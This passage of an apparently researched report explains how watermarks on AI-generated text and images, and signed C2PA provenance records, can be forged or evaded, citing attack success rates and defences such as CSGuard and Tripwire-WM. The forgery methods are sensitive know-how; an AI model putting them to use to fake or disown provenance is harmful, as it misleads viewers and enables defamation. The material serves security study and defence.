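This definition permits deception that readers might well call forgery. Someone could copy a long signed passage, add a libellous paragraph, and still get a positive result for the whole document. Detection software should therefore show which passage the signature covers.

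The scheme is also fragile and needs a lot of text. If each block has ℓ tokens and the signature has s bits, one signed unit takes ℓ(1 + s) tokens. A surviving extract may start in the middle of a unit, so *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) requires an unbroken run of 2ℓ(1 + s) tokens to ensure that it contains a complete one. With 10-token blocks and a 300-bit signature, that is 6,020 tokens, far longer than most chatbot answers. Changing one word in every 3,000 tokens could destroy the watermark.

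The scheme reduces text quality very little. Without the public key, nobody can feasibly distinguish its output from the model's ordinary text, provided that each block could have been worded in many ways. Fairoze and colleagues add an error-correcting code, which lets the detector recover the signature even if a limited number of blocks had too few possible wordings. According to *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, an earlier signature scheme called Bileve does reduce quality because it distorts the text to fit the signature in.

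Christ and Gunn built another watermark from pseudorandom codes, which look random to anyone without the key but can be decoded despite some errors. The basic version survives a fair amount of editing but can be forged. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) write in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that embedding a signature makes the watermark unforgeable but no longer robust to editing.

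The conflict is a matter of logic if unforgeability has its usual meaning for digital signatures, where any text the key holder did not sign counts as a forgery. Let t be a genuine text and t′ the same text with two words changed. A robust detector has to accept t′, and a strictly unforgeable one has to reject it. Lin and colleagues avoid the contradiction by deciding in advance how similar two texts must be to count as the same. They write Φ(f, t) = 1 if f is close enough to t or to part of it, and require that, except with negligible probability,

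Detect(pk, f) = true if and only if Φ(f, tᵢ) = 1 for some genuine text tᵢ

To make the watermark both robust and unforgeable, each block of text carries a signature of the block before it. The signature covers a hash that reveals whether two blocks are similar, so it remains valid after a limited number of substitutions.

The construction is a theoretical advance with practical limits. It tolerates substituted characters but not insertions, which can push all the later blocks out of alignment. The guarantee against forgery does not cover the last block, because no later block signs it. The altered medical advice would still pass, because changing two words leaves the text close to the original.

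Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of closeness could show who is to blame in every case, so they add a way to recover the original wording from the edited text. If the model wrote "safe" and the circulated version says "dangerous", a reader could then see that the change came from whoever edited the text.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) analyses a scheme that signs a text's meaning, represented by an embedding, instead of its exact words. The scheme accepts any content whose embedding is close to the signed one, so it is secure only if nobody can find different content with a matching embedding. Standard text embeddings do not meet that condition, because they often miss small edits that reverse the meaning. As of October 2026, no cryptographic watermark for text was robust, fast and publicly checkable, according to Milis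 and colleagues.

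## Forging watermarks in images

A forger can put a company's watermark on a hateful or illegal picture that its model never made, just as with text. With images, a forger can also watermark a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as AI-generated. This becomes more tempting as people trust detectors more. In 2026 a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread during speculation about his health, and its SynthID watermark exposed it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A politician could use the same detector to disown a real photograph if someone could add the watermark to it.

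### Patterns that repeat from picture to picture

The simplest image watermarks add the same faint pattern to every picture. If x is a clean picture and w is the pattern, the marked picture is x + w. Nobody can separate the two in a single picture without knowing one of them, but the average of n marked pictures is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n + w

As n grows, the first term becomes a smooth blur, while w keeps its full strength. Suppose the brightness at one point varies by about 40 levels (out of 255) between pictures and the watermark raises it by 1. Averaging 100 pictures reduces this variation to 40/√100, or 4 levels, which still hides the watermark at that point. Averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.4 levels, and the watermark stands out. A forger may need far fewer pictures, because a detector combines evidence from the whole picture and may accept a rough copy of the pattern.

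A generative model can learn a repeated pattern more accurately than averaging can recover it. Stable Diffusion learned Getty's banner because so many pictures had it, and an invisible pattern can be just as regular. *WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) deliberately trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures with the same watermark, so the model learned the watermark as a normal feature. When the model restored a slightly noisy copy of an unmarked picture, it added the watermark. The forger needs neither the watermarking program nor the detector.

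The detectors for four research schemes accepted an average of 97% of the forgeries as genuine. The forgeries changed the pictures very little, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 33 decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and people generally cannot see the difference above 30, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The detectors in this test had a lenient false positive rate of 5%. Two of the schemes hide a 32-bit message, and at that rate only 22 bits have to match. Keeping the rate below one in a million would require 30 matching bits, or 94%. Forgeries of one of these schemes matched 85–89% of the bits on average, so a detector with that stricter threshold would probably have rejected many of them.

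Amazon's watermark was the only commercial one in the study. The team generated 5,000 pictures with Amazon's Titan model, learned the watermark from them and added it to 400 other pictures, including real photographs. Amazon's detector found the watermark in 399 of them, nearly always at its highest confidence level, and the forged pictures had a PSNR of 32–33. An earlier method based on averaging fooled the detector only 28–42% of the time and changed the pictures more, with a PSNR of about 24. Dong and colleagues say generating 20,000 pictures costs about $800, so 5,000 would cost about $200.

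Dong and colleagues reported the weakness to Amazon, which released an update on 28 March 2025 that it said made detection more robust. They do not say whether they repeated the attack after the update, so their result may not apply to Amazon's current system.

### Copying a watermark from one picture

Varying the pattern from picture to picture defeats averaging, but a forger may need only one marked picture. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer clean photographs to copies with artificial ripples, lines and noise. The training included no real watermarks, but the model could still estimate which faint features of a single marked picture did not belong there. The team then added those features to other pictures.

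The test covered four research schemes, with 100 marked pictures for each, and measured the percentage of the hidden message's bits that the detector read correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The scores were 100% for CIN, 83% for both MBRS and Video Seal, and 61% for TrustMark, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 31.3 dB.

These scores measure the share of correct bits, not how often a detector accepts the forgery. A detector can accept a long message with a smaller share of correct bits than a short one. Guessing would get about 128 of the MBRS message's 256 bits right, give or take 8, whereas 83% is about 212. A detector looking for that particular message would almost certainly accept the forgery, but TrustMark's 61% is much less convincing.

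Varying the pattern isn't enough to prevent forgery, as the results for Video Seal, which some of the same researchers developed, show. Its pattern depends heavily on the picture, so averaging 100 pictures recovered only 59% of the bits. But its detector tends not to depend on the picture, so it can still read a watermark copied from a different one. TrustMark's detector, like its pattern, seems to depend on the picture, which may explain why its watermark was so hard to forge. Souček and colleagues therefore recommend training detectors to reject watermarks copied from other pictures.

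### Running generation backwards

Watermarks in a picture's starting noise resist both of these attacks. When Dong and colleagues tried their attack on one such scheme, Tree-Ring, only 3–6% of the forgeries passed a detector with a 5% false positive rate, about what chance would produce. *SemBind* (2026) reports that averaging also fails against most of these schemes because the signal differs from picture to picture.

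But these watermarks can be forged without the secret key. Many detectors run generation backwards to recover the noise, then use the key to look for the pattern. Only the second step needs the key, so anyone with a similar model can do the first and obtain roughly the same noise, with the watermark still in it. This lets a forger reuse the watermark without being able to read it.

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, showed two ways to forge a watermark from a single marked picture. Both start by running generation backwards on that picture to recover its initial noise. In reprompting, the forger generates a new picture from this noise with a different prompt. In imprinting, the forger subtly alters an existing photograph until it yields nearly the same noise when generation is run backwards. On pictures from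 the generator FLUX.1, imprinting succeeded up to 95% of the time, but the PSNR, which measures how closely the altered picture matches the original, fell to about 20, so the change may be visible.

Two later studies repeated these attacks to test defences. *CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried reprompting on six schemes, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 to forge the watermarks of pictures from the larger SDXL, and succeeded 91–100% of the time. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that a watermark can be forged even when its noise is indistinguishable from ordinary random noise without the key. It attacked two such schemes, with the detectors' false positive rate set at one in a million. When the forger had the owner's model, the detectors accepted 92–97% of reprompted pictures and 99–100% of imprinted ones. When the forger used an older version of Stable Diffusion,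 they accepted 69–87% of reprompted pictures and 98–100% of imprinted ones.

| Study | Marked pictures needed | Systems attacked | Result | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 5,000 | Four research schemes | 86–100% accepted, with a 5% false positive rate | 31–35 |
| Dong and colleagues | 5,000 | Amazon's commercial system, before its update | 99–100% accepted | 32–33 |
| Souček and colleagues | 1 | Four research schemes | 61–100% of message bits correct | 31 |
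| Müller and colleagues | 1 | Research schemes that mark the starting noise | Up to 95% accepted for imprinting on FLUX.1 | About 20 |

Only the Amazon test used a company's own detector. In the other tests, researchers applied published watermarks themselves, so the success rates may not carry over to commercial services.

### The dispute over SynthID

Weatherbed (2026) reported in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* for The Verge that a software developer claimed in April 2026 to have reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's watermarking system. The developer claimed to be able to strip the watermark from generated pictures and insert it into others. According to AI Directory's *developer claims google synthid watermark can be copied or weakened*, the developer had no special access and worked out the pattern by averaging about 200 pictures from Gemini. The Verge's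 verdict on the claim was "Kind of, but not really," and Google denied it.

Claims about removing a watermark and claims about inserting one need different evidence. Anyone can weaken a watermark without understanding it, for example by damaging the picture, but inserting one requires reproducing enough of the signal for the detector to register it. On removal, the developer claimed only that the method could make the watermark hard to detect in some pictures. Google replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". That statement does not rule out occasional removal and does not mention insertion, though The Verge reported that Google rejected the claim as a whole.

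The figure of 200 pictures is plausible if SynthID repeats much of its pattern from one picture to the next. Souček and colleagues averaged only 100 pictures and recovered all of CIN's message bits and 91% of MBRS's. But they recovered little from Video Seal, and outsiders do not know how much SynthID's pattern varies. Something that shows up in an average could be the watermark, part of it, or an unrelated regularity in the generator's pictures. Researchers can test this by adding it to photographs in which Google's detector has found no watermark and checking whether the detector then finds one.

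AI Productivity pointed out that neither side had produced a rigorous third-party test, and no published test appears to have settled the question since. *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, an article in the French trade press, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression. That makes it harder to remove but not necessarily harder to insert, since watermarks in the starting noise can survive heavy editing and are still easy to copy.

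Dong and colleagues could not try their attack on SynthID because its detector was closed, but anyone can use the detector now, so an independent test would be easier. Testers would have to check each photograph before altering it, because a positive result on a real photograph does not prove forgery. In October, Full Fact (2026) found that the detector had flagged apparently real pictures posted by politicians.

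### Varying the message or the key

A provider can make a watermark pattern harder to learn by varying it. Dong and colleagues tested a system that gave each picture one of 100 hidden messages and accepted any of them. When they learned the patterns from 5,000 marked pictures, 73–78% of their forgeries still passed, at a 5% false positive rate. With 20,000 pictures, 93–96% passed. The defence raised the cost of the attack to about $800, by their estimate, but did not prevent it.

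Choosing a key at random for each picture also makes the watermark harder to learn from many examples. But a watermark copied from a single picture is valid whichever key the provider used, so random keys do not stop the attacks by Souček and colleagues or by Müller and colleagues.

A provider might instead look for signs of damage, since forged watermarks tend to be less robust than genuine ones. In tests by Dong and colleagues, blur, noise and compression usually destroyed more of a forged message than of a genuine one. But a genuine picture that had already lost some quality was hard to tell from a forgery. Pictures lose quality when people compress, resize or filter them, so this test would reject many genuine ones.

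### Adding a secret to the generation process

Forgers can copy a watermark from the starting noise because anyone with a similar model can run generation backwards. CSGuard, the defence that Lai and colleagues developed, makes this depend on a secret. The secret is a matrix A, a grid of numbers that converts the model's working estimate of the picture, z, into a shorter list, Az. From a certain point in the generation process, the program adjusts each estimate so that this list equals a fixed target, y:

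z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y)

A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, gives the smallest change to z that makes a given correction to the short list. Suppose z is (3, 5), A adds the two numbers, and y is 10. The sum is 8, 2 too small, so the program adds 1 to each number and gets (4, 6). In the real system, z has thousands of numbers and y comes from the picture's own earlier state, so the adjustments hardly affect the picture's quality.

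The detector makes the same adjustments when it runs generation backwards, so it recovers the starting noise fairly accurately. A forger without A reverses generation differently and gets a distorted version of the noise. In the main test, detectors read 96% of the message bits correctly in genuine pictures but only 70% in forged ones. Reprompting succeeded 28.12% of the time against CSGuard, compared with 100% against the watermark on which CSGuard is built, and every genuine picture still passed.

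The test was probably small, since the reported rates are all consistent with batches of 32 pictures. If so, 28.12% is 9 forgeries out of 32, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 45%. The test assumed that the forger used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the provider used SDXL. Against PixArt, which has a different architecture, the same forger succeeded 6.25% of the time.

CSGuard offers little protection against a forger who uses the provider's own model or a closely related one. When Lai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to attack pictures from version 1.5, 87.5% of the forgeries passed, and 93.75% passed when they attacked pictures from version 2.1 itself. A separate check on the recovered noise distinguished forged pictures from genuine ones about 80% of the time in these cases, compared with 100% when the models differed more. CSGuard is therefore better suited to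 a company that keeps its model private than to one that publishes the weights.

An approximate copy of the secret matrix did little to help forgers. Even with an estimate whose similarity to the real matrix was 0.96, where 1 is identical, they succeeded only 37.5% of the time. CSGuard also completely blocked the attack by Dong and colleagues.

### Checking the watermark against the picture

Another defence ties the watermark to what the picture shows, so that it no longer fits if a forger moves it to a different picture. SemBind mixes a code for the picture's content into the starting noise. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it greatly reduced forgery but still accepted 17–61% of reprompted pictures from a forger who had the owner's model. When SemBind does reject a forgery, the detector gives the same result as for an unmarked photograph, so the owner never learns of the attack.

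Wang and colleagues proposed Tripwire-WM, a scheme that also reports forgeries to the owner. It uses a part of the starting noise that existing watermarks leave free. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each with a sign and a size. The signs hold the underlying watermark, which includes a serial number for the picture. Tripwire-WM uses the sizes to store a 128-bit summary of what the picture shows.

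The summary has to be in the noise before the model generates the picture, so the program first makes a draft from noise whose values have the same signs. It summarises the draft, stores the summary in the sizes of the noise values and then generates the final picture. The two pictures differ in detail but come from the same prompt, and the researchers trained the summarising network to give such pictures similar summaries. Making each picture twice increased the time from 3 seconds to 6.

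A forger who copies the noise also copies the summary, which still describes the original picture. If the original showed a cat and the forgery shows a riot, the detector finds a valid watermark whose summary does not match the image. This mismatch is positive evidence of forgery, whereas a missing watermark could have many causes.

Heavy blurring or compression can also make the summary in a genuine picture unreadable. An error-correcting code with a built-in checksum lets the detector either recover the exact summary or report failure. The chance that it returns a wrong summary is below one in 2 million.

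A failure to read the summary could still mean either damage or a forger who replaced the sizes to hide the mismatch. To tell these apart, the detector looks for other traces of the owner's numbers. Each size can take one of two values, depending on the bit it stores. For example, 0.2 might stand for 0 and 1.41 for 1. The average of the two, about 0.8, is the same whichever bit the owner stored, and the detector can recalculate it from the serial number and the secret key. It then computes

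T = √d · r

where d is 16,384 and r is the correlation between these averages and the sizes recovered from the picture. In a damaged genuine picture, the recovered sizes still follow the averages slightly. If a forger has replaced them with unrelated numbers, r should be about zero. The threshold for T is 2, and since √d is 128, a correlation of just 0.016 reaches it.

| Watermark in the signs | Summary in the sizes | Verdict | Alert to the owner |
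|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | Not checked | Unwatermarked | No |
| Found | Readable and matches the picture | Watermarked | No |
| Found | Readable but does not match | Forged | Yes |
| Found | Unreadable, T at least 2 | Unverified | No |
| Found | Unreadable, T below 2 | Forged | Yes |

Tripwire-WM accepted 99.0–99.6% of undamaged genuine pictures and flagged at most 1% as forged. After blurring, compression and similar changes, it accepted at least 85% and flagged at most 1%. An earlier check, which measured how far the recovered noise differed from the original, flagged 96–98% of blurred genuine pictures as forged.

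No imprinted pictures passed Tripwire-WM, which flagged 98–100% of them as forged. When the forger used the owner's model, at most 1.8% of reprompted pictures passed if the original prompts were everyday captions, and 11–13% passed if the prompts were the kind that Stable Diffusion users write. The detector flagged 78–94% of these reprompted forgeries. It flagged fewer when the forger used an older model, mainly because more of those forgeries lost the watermark altogether.

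### Which forgers can still succeed

Tripwire-WM is weakest when the forgery resembles the original. With the user-style prompts, about a quarter of forgeries passed when the old and new prompts were most alike, compared with about 4% when they had least in common. The summary may record that a picture shows a dog, for example, but not which dog. A forger who changes only the person in a scene can therefore succeed. This is a serious gap because a defamatory picture may need no other change.

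Forgers who know how the scheme works can also try to avoid the alert. One way of replacing the sizes got 13.6% of forgeries classed as unverified instead of forged. No such method got more than 1.8% accepted, so the replacement mainly hid some failed attempts from the owner.

The scheme relies on keeping its summarising network secret, so a leak of that network would be much more damaging. A forger who had it could get up to 83% of forgeries accepted by making tiny changes to the picture. An extra check stopped all of these, but Wang and colleagues did not test it against forgers who had adapted to it. They also assume that forgers cannot query the detector, whose answers would gradually reveal how the network works. A detector open to everyone, like Google's, would have to limit queries, which would also restrict the journalists and fact-checkers who use it.

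The owner would still have to investigate the alerts. Suppose people submit a million genuine marked pictures and 1,000 forgeries. If the detector reports 0.5% of the genuine pictures and 94% of the forgeries, the owner receives 5,000 false alerts and 940 correct ones. Each alert includes the serial number of the original picture, so an owner that has kept a copy can compare it with the submitted picture and quickly dismiss most false alerts. But keeping copies means storing what users generate, and without them the owner would have much less evidence for judging an alert.

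## Signed provenance records that vouch for false content

A forger can move an invisible watermark from one picture to another, but this does not work with a Content Credentials record, because its signature covers a digest of one particular file. In three failures in 2025 and 2026, a genuine key was used to sign a false statement, without anyone stealing the key or breaking the signature. Checking software accepted the result because the signature was valid.

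### From the shutter to the viewer

A record comes about in several steps, which C2PA and its specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describe:

1. The camera writes its assertions, which may include its model, the time and place, and a thumbnail of the picture. The standard defines 20 kinds and lets companies add their own. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the record to the file.
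2. To compute that hash, the camera digests the bytes of the file. It has to leave out the space that the record itself will occupy, because a record cannot contain a digest of itself.
3. The camera signs the claim and attaches its certificate, which has to lead back to an authority on the C2PA Trust List. This list is separate from the ones that web browsers use.
4. It sends a digest to a time-stamp authority, a server that signs the digest together with the current time. A camera with no connection can add this timestamp later, as long as its certificate has not expired.
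5. It may also add a signed statement that nobody had revoked the certificate. C2PA recommends this but does not require it.
6. The viewer's software checks the digest, the signatures and the certificate, then displays the assertions.

The timestamp keeps a record usable after the certificate expires. Without one, the record becomes invalid on the expiry date, because software cannot determine whether the camera signed before or after that date.

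A photo editor that supports the standard adds a new record and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", along with the result of checking that version's record. Only the newest record has to match the current file, and the older ones supply its history. In September 2026, Google Messages users on Android became able to view this history by pressing and holding a picture, tapping "Info" and looking for "How this was made". Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, points out that the feature does not show whether a picture is real.

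The checks on a signed provenance record don't examine the scene itself, so a claim with a valid signature can still be false. The camera signs whatever its software delivers as a photograph, so the record is only as reliable as every component between the lens and the signing key.

### The Nikon camera that signed someone else's picture

Nikon added signing as a beta feature to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within days, Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges a new shot with a picture already on the memory card. The camera signed the merged picture without checking where the stored one had come from.

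In Horshack's first test, the stored picture came from a second Z6 III that had no signing feature, and the new shot added nothing visible. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, the result still passed the online check from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard. The AI-generated pug followed some weeks later, as an exact digital copy of the generated image rather than a photograph of a screen.

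The cryptography worked as intended, but the camera lacked a rule about what it could sign. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should refuse unsigned pictures in this mode, and Horshack suggested that it should not sign multiple exposures at all. The standard would also allow a camera to list the stored picture as an ingredient instead, which would show viewers that part of the image had no record of its own. Photographers could then still sign multiple exposures, but viewers would have to read the details.

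Nikon first replied that it was investigating. It then suspended the service and told users that the affected credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. A forger would not connect the camera, so revocation mattered more, because it applies to the certificate whether or not the camera is connected.

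But revocation works only if the verification software checks for it. PetaPixel reported that the available tools could check whether Nikon had revoked a certificate but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced them to check, the forged pictures failed verification. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to change the default, and said Nikon had done everything it could.

heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon also switched off its own verification service, for all its cameras, while other sites still accepted the forgeries. The column thought the actual damage was probably small, because few people used the system yet. It proposed that camera makers check each other's new firmware for such gaps, even if this delays a product.

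A live check needs an internet connection and lets the certificate authority see which certificates people are looking up, which are understandable reasons for not checking by default. Storing the certificate's status in the file avoids both problems, but that status dates from when the camera or a later program added it. A forgery made before Nikon discovered the flaw could contain a genuine statement that the certificate was in good standing, and only a fresh check would catch a problem discovered later.

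### The phone that signed an AI image

C2PA's general answer to faulty products is its Conformance Program, which assesses cameras and apps because the standard does not specify how companies build them. An authority considers the product's design and the device's current security before issuing a certificate, which records the security level. The Pixel Camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones reached Assurance Level 2, the highest level defined. Google's Lynch and Hanna (2025) wrote that a mobile app could reach this level only on Android.

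Security researcher David Buchanan targeted the Pixel app. On 25 August, Buchanan published an AI-generated image in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026). A checking site accepted the image as an unedited Pixel Camera photograph. Buchanan also posted a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it.

Before Google gives a phone signing credentials, the phone's hardware has to produce an attestation, a signed report on its condition. The report covers whether the startup software is locked and genuine and whether the phone has the latest security update. Someone who exploits a flaw to take full control of a running phone changes none of this, so the phone still passes the check.

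The secret key sits in a secure chip that never releases it, even to someone with full control of the phone. But the chip cannot distinguish camera data from any other data, so it signs whatever the phone's operating system sends it. Protecting the key more carefully therefore does not stop someone who controls the operating system from getting fabricated data signed.

Buchanan says the relevant companies had at least 90 days' notice. Later on the day of publication, the label disappeared from the YouTube video, and Buchanan concluded that Google had probably removed it by hand. Buchanan replaced the link with one to another video. The original file's signature remains valid wherever else people check it, because removing a label from one video doesn't change the signature.

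Buchanan argues that nobody can realistically repair signing on Android. Companies can patch software flaws, but new ones keep appearing, and a public exploit worked on fully updated Pixels when the article came out. Cheap physical attacks on a phone's hardware are even harder to fix in phones that people already own. One such attack stopped working on an inexpensive Samsung phone after an update, so phones can gain some protection later. Still, a high assurance level makes forgery harder but not impossible, and the certificate doesn't show whether someone has since taken over the phone.

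How much this matters depends on who wants to deceive. Most people who post a fake picture would not take over a phone first. But governments and phone-forensics companies can keep stocks of unpublished exploits, as Buchanan points out, and may have strong reasons to fabricate evidence. One person with a compromised phone could also sign pictures for many others.

Suppose 20% of the genuine news photographs an editor receives have a valid camera signature, as do 0.1% of the fakes. A signature then multiplies the odds that a photograph is genuine by 200. If signatures go on sale and 2% of fakes have one, the multiplier drops to 10. For a photograph that seemed equally likely to be genuine or fake, a valid signature would then raise the probability that it is genuine to 91%, rather than 99.5%. A signature would still be useful evidence, but the editor would need to telephone the photographer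 as well.

Lynch and Hanna describe a certificate system in which nobody can link a Pixel photograph to its photographer or to other photographs. This protects someone who documents government abuses, but it also means that an outsider who identifies one forgery cannot use its certificate to find others from the same phone.

### A timestamp older than the picture

A time-stamp authority is an independent server that signs a digest together with the time the digest arrived. Even if the device is dishonest, the signature shows that the data behind the digest existed by then. The authority does not receive the picture itself, so it cannot check what the picture shows.

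On 2 October 2026, Buchanan presented a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026). Its trusted timestamp dated the photograph to hours before the draw. Buchanan did photograph a ticket that day, but changed the numbers in the image after the draw. The signatures remained valid because they did not cover the picture.

The standard lets a record exclude parts of a file from the hash. For example, if a hash simply added up the numbers in a file, a ticket with 4, 8 and 15 would have a digest of 27. Changing the 15 to 16 would raise the digest to 28, and the check would fail. If the record excluded all three numbers, the digest would be 0 both before and after the change, and the check would pass. Buchanan's record excluded the whole file, so the signatures from the camera's key and the time-stamp authority covered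 none of its content.

An ordinary camera app would not write such a record. The trick requires a signer who controls what goes into the record, so it builds on the kind of compromise Buchanan had shown in August. It goes further than that demonstration, after which a sceptical editor could still have relied on the independent timestamp to rule out later changes to the picture. Checking tools that Buchanan tried in October reported nothing unusual about the lottery ticket.

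Exclusions exist for practical reasons. In a PNG image, for example, each block of data has a checksum, a short number used to detect transmission errors. Embedding the record changes a checksum, so if the hash covered it, the record would no longer match the file. In May 2025, version 2.2 of the standard also began to allow exclusions for some ordinary metadata (descriptive details stored with a picture), which could let an agency correct a caption without invalidating the record.

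In June 2025, the forensics researcher Neal Krawetz listed large exclusions among the C2PA standard's flaws, because anyone can alter the excluded bytes without detection. He did so although C2PA had stated that version 2.1, from September 2024, addressed every publicly disclosed security vulnerability. Buchanan later showed that a signer could exploit the exclusions on purpose.

Software can easily reject a record that excludes the entire file. Smaller exclusions are harder to judge, because changing a few bytes in the right place can sometimes alter how a whole picture looks. Buchanan proposes that the standard specify exactly which parts of each file format a record may exclude, and require checking software to enforce those limits. This would be a sensible fix, but it would protect only people whose software has the new rule. The Nikon case showed the same problem with revocation.

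The Pixel 10 can also produce trusted timestamps without contacting a server. This is convenient in places with no signal, but it means no independent party confirms the time. Buchanan has not tested the feature and is sceptical of it.

### Photographing a screen

Even if a manufacturer fixed all these faults, a forger could still display a generated picture on a good screen and photograph it. The camera's sensor would capture real light and the camera would record the correct time, so nothing in the record would be technically false.

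heise online's column disputes that this defeats the system. It argues that a record is about who took a picture, where and when, so a photograph of the US president is hardly credible if an unknown person took it in a German village. A well-known agency photographer outside the White House would be more convincing. This is a good argument for pictures with a named photographer and a reliable location. It is much weaker for designs that deliberately hide the photographer's identity, as Google's and Apple's do.

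Another answer is to measure depth. Sony advertises that its *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the camera photographed a real, three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. According to heise online, cameras that support the standard often store autofocus data on the distance to different parts of a scene.

The principle is the same as with two eyes. Seen from two slightly different points, near objects shift more than distant ones. For two objects at distances Z₁ and Z₂, the difference between their shifts on the sensor is approximately

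f · b · (1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂)

where f is the focal length of the lens and b is the distance between the two viewpoints. With a 50 mm lens and viewpoints 10 mm apart, objects 1 and 2 metres away differ by 0.25 mm, which is easy to measure. The same two objects shown on a screen facing the camera are equally far away, so the difference is zero. (A tilted screen has some depth, but its surface still forms a plane.)

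For buildings 100 and 200 metres away, the difference is only 0.0025 mm, less than the width of a pixel on a typical full-frame camera, so this kind of check could hardly distinguish a distant skyline from a picture of one. Documents, posters and paintings are also flat, even when photographed honestly. Detecting depth is therefore useful evidence that the photograph does not show a screen, but failing to detect it is weak evidence of deception.

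Depth data also cannot reveal whether people staged the scene. Sony warns that its reports do not verify claims about what a photograph shows. As of December 2026, the service covers still pictures but not video, and the signing licence costs $24.99 a year. The price is small for a professional, but any extra step reduces the number of honest photographs that are signed.

### Apple's signature at the sensor

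In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) criticised C2PA-based systems for attaching the record after capture, which leaves the picture exposed to a compromised operating system before it is signed. Buchanan had predicted in August that Apple's control over its hardware and software would give it a significant advantage, and might push attackers towards photographing screens.

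Apple moves the first signature into the camera sensor. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes how the system works, drawing partly on a briefing from Apple:

1. Each sensor creates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it. Apple certifies the matching public key.
2. When the user selects the mode, the sensor restarts in a state in which it cannot alter the pixels, and it signs the raw data immediately after capture. The phone's security chip signs details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom.
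3. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative", which is not yet a viewable picture.
4. If the user chooses to develop it, the phone sends the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. They check the signatures and confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone.
5. The servers do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable and sign it with a signature that is the same for all Reference Images.

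The user keeps the normal photograph too and can edit it freely. Anything removed from that version still appears in the Reference Image.

This design addresses the weaknesses in the Nikon and Pixel cases. No one can pass off a stored picture as a new exposure, because the signature comes from the sensor. Someone who takes over the operating system can withhold or damage the pixels, but cannot substitute others without invalidating that signature. Apple says the processing takes place on servers whose software outside experts can examine.

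Apple also establishes an earliest and a latest possible time for each photograph. The phone collects a signed token from Apple's time service every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels, so the signature cannot be older than the token. After the shot, the phone obtains a second token, which sets the latest possible time. If the last token before a photograph is from 14:15 and the next is from 14:21, the photograph was taken between those times. An ordinary timestamp would establish only that it existed by 14:21. If the phone has been offline since the morning, the interval starts in the morning, so it is still correct but less informative.

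Apple says it can revoke single photographs or everything from one sensor, since "no security system is perfect" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). This is more precise than Nikon's revocation of every certificate it had issued. Outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone, so a photographer stays anonymous even if Apple revokes a picture.

Apple uses a private AI model to find suspicious pictures by scoring whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. If pictures from one sensor drift too far from what is expected, Apple can revoke them all. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible because publishing the method would help forgers. But the score is a probability, and a mistaken score could invalidate an honest photographer's pictures for reasons the photographer can't examine.

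The obvious remaining gap is a photograph of a screen, which still fits Apple's promise of "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor". Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the fraud model checks for photographs of existing images, although specialist camera apps have done so for some time. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised the same objection when the design came out, and also questioned how far the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

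Reference Image appears stronger than the systems that failed, but the evidence so far is mainly Apple's account of its own design. Google's app had the highest rating available until someone attacked it. Apple's approach also has a narrower purpose, because it shows what the sensor captured, whereas C2PA can describe later changes to a picture and the tools used. A newspaper that crops and brightens its photographs may want both.

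### Records that platforms remove

A sound provenance record can't help viewers who never receive it. C2PA acknowledges that records are routinely lost or corrupted when platforms distribute files. Social media sites resize and compress pictures, which changes the bytes, so the hash would no longer match even if the site kept the record. To preserve the history, the site has to sign a new record that lists the original as an ingredient and describes the change. Viewers then have to trust the site as well as the original signer.

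Paoli (2026) reports in *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* that Microsoft's researchers asked platforms to preserve provenance records during upload. Until most platforms do, a missing record is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. In the editor's example, where 20% of genuine photographs and 0.1% of fakes have a signature, a missing signature lowers the odds that a photograph is genuine by about 20%. If platforms strip nine in ten records from both groups, it lowers the odds by only 2%. Surviving records are as informative as before, but viewers seldom see them.

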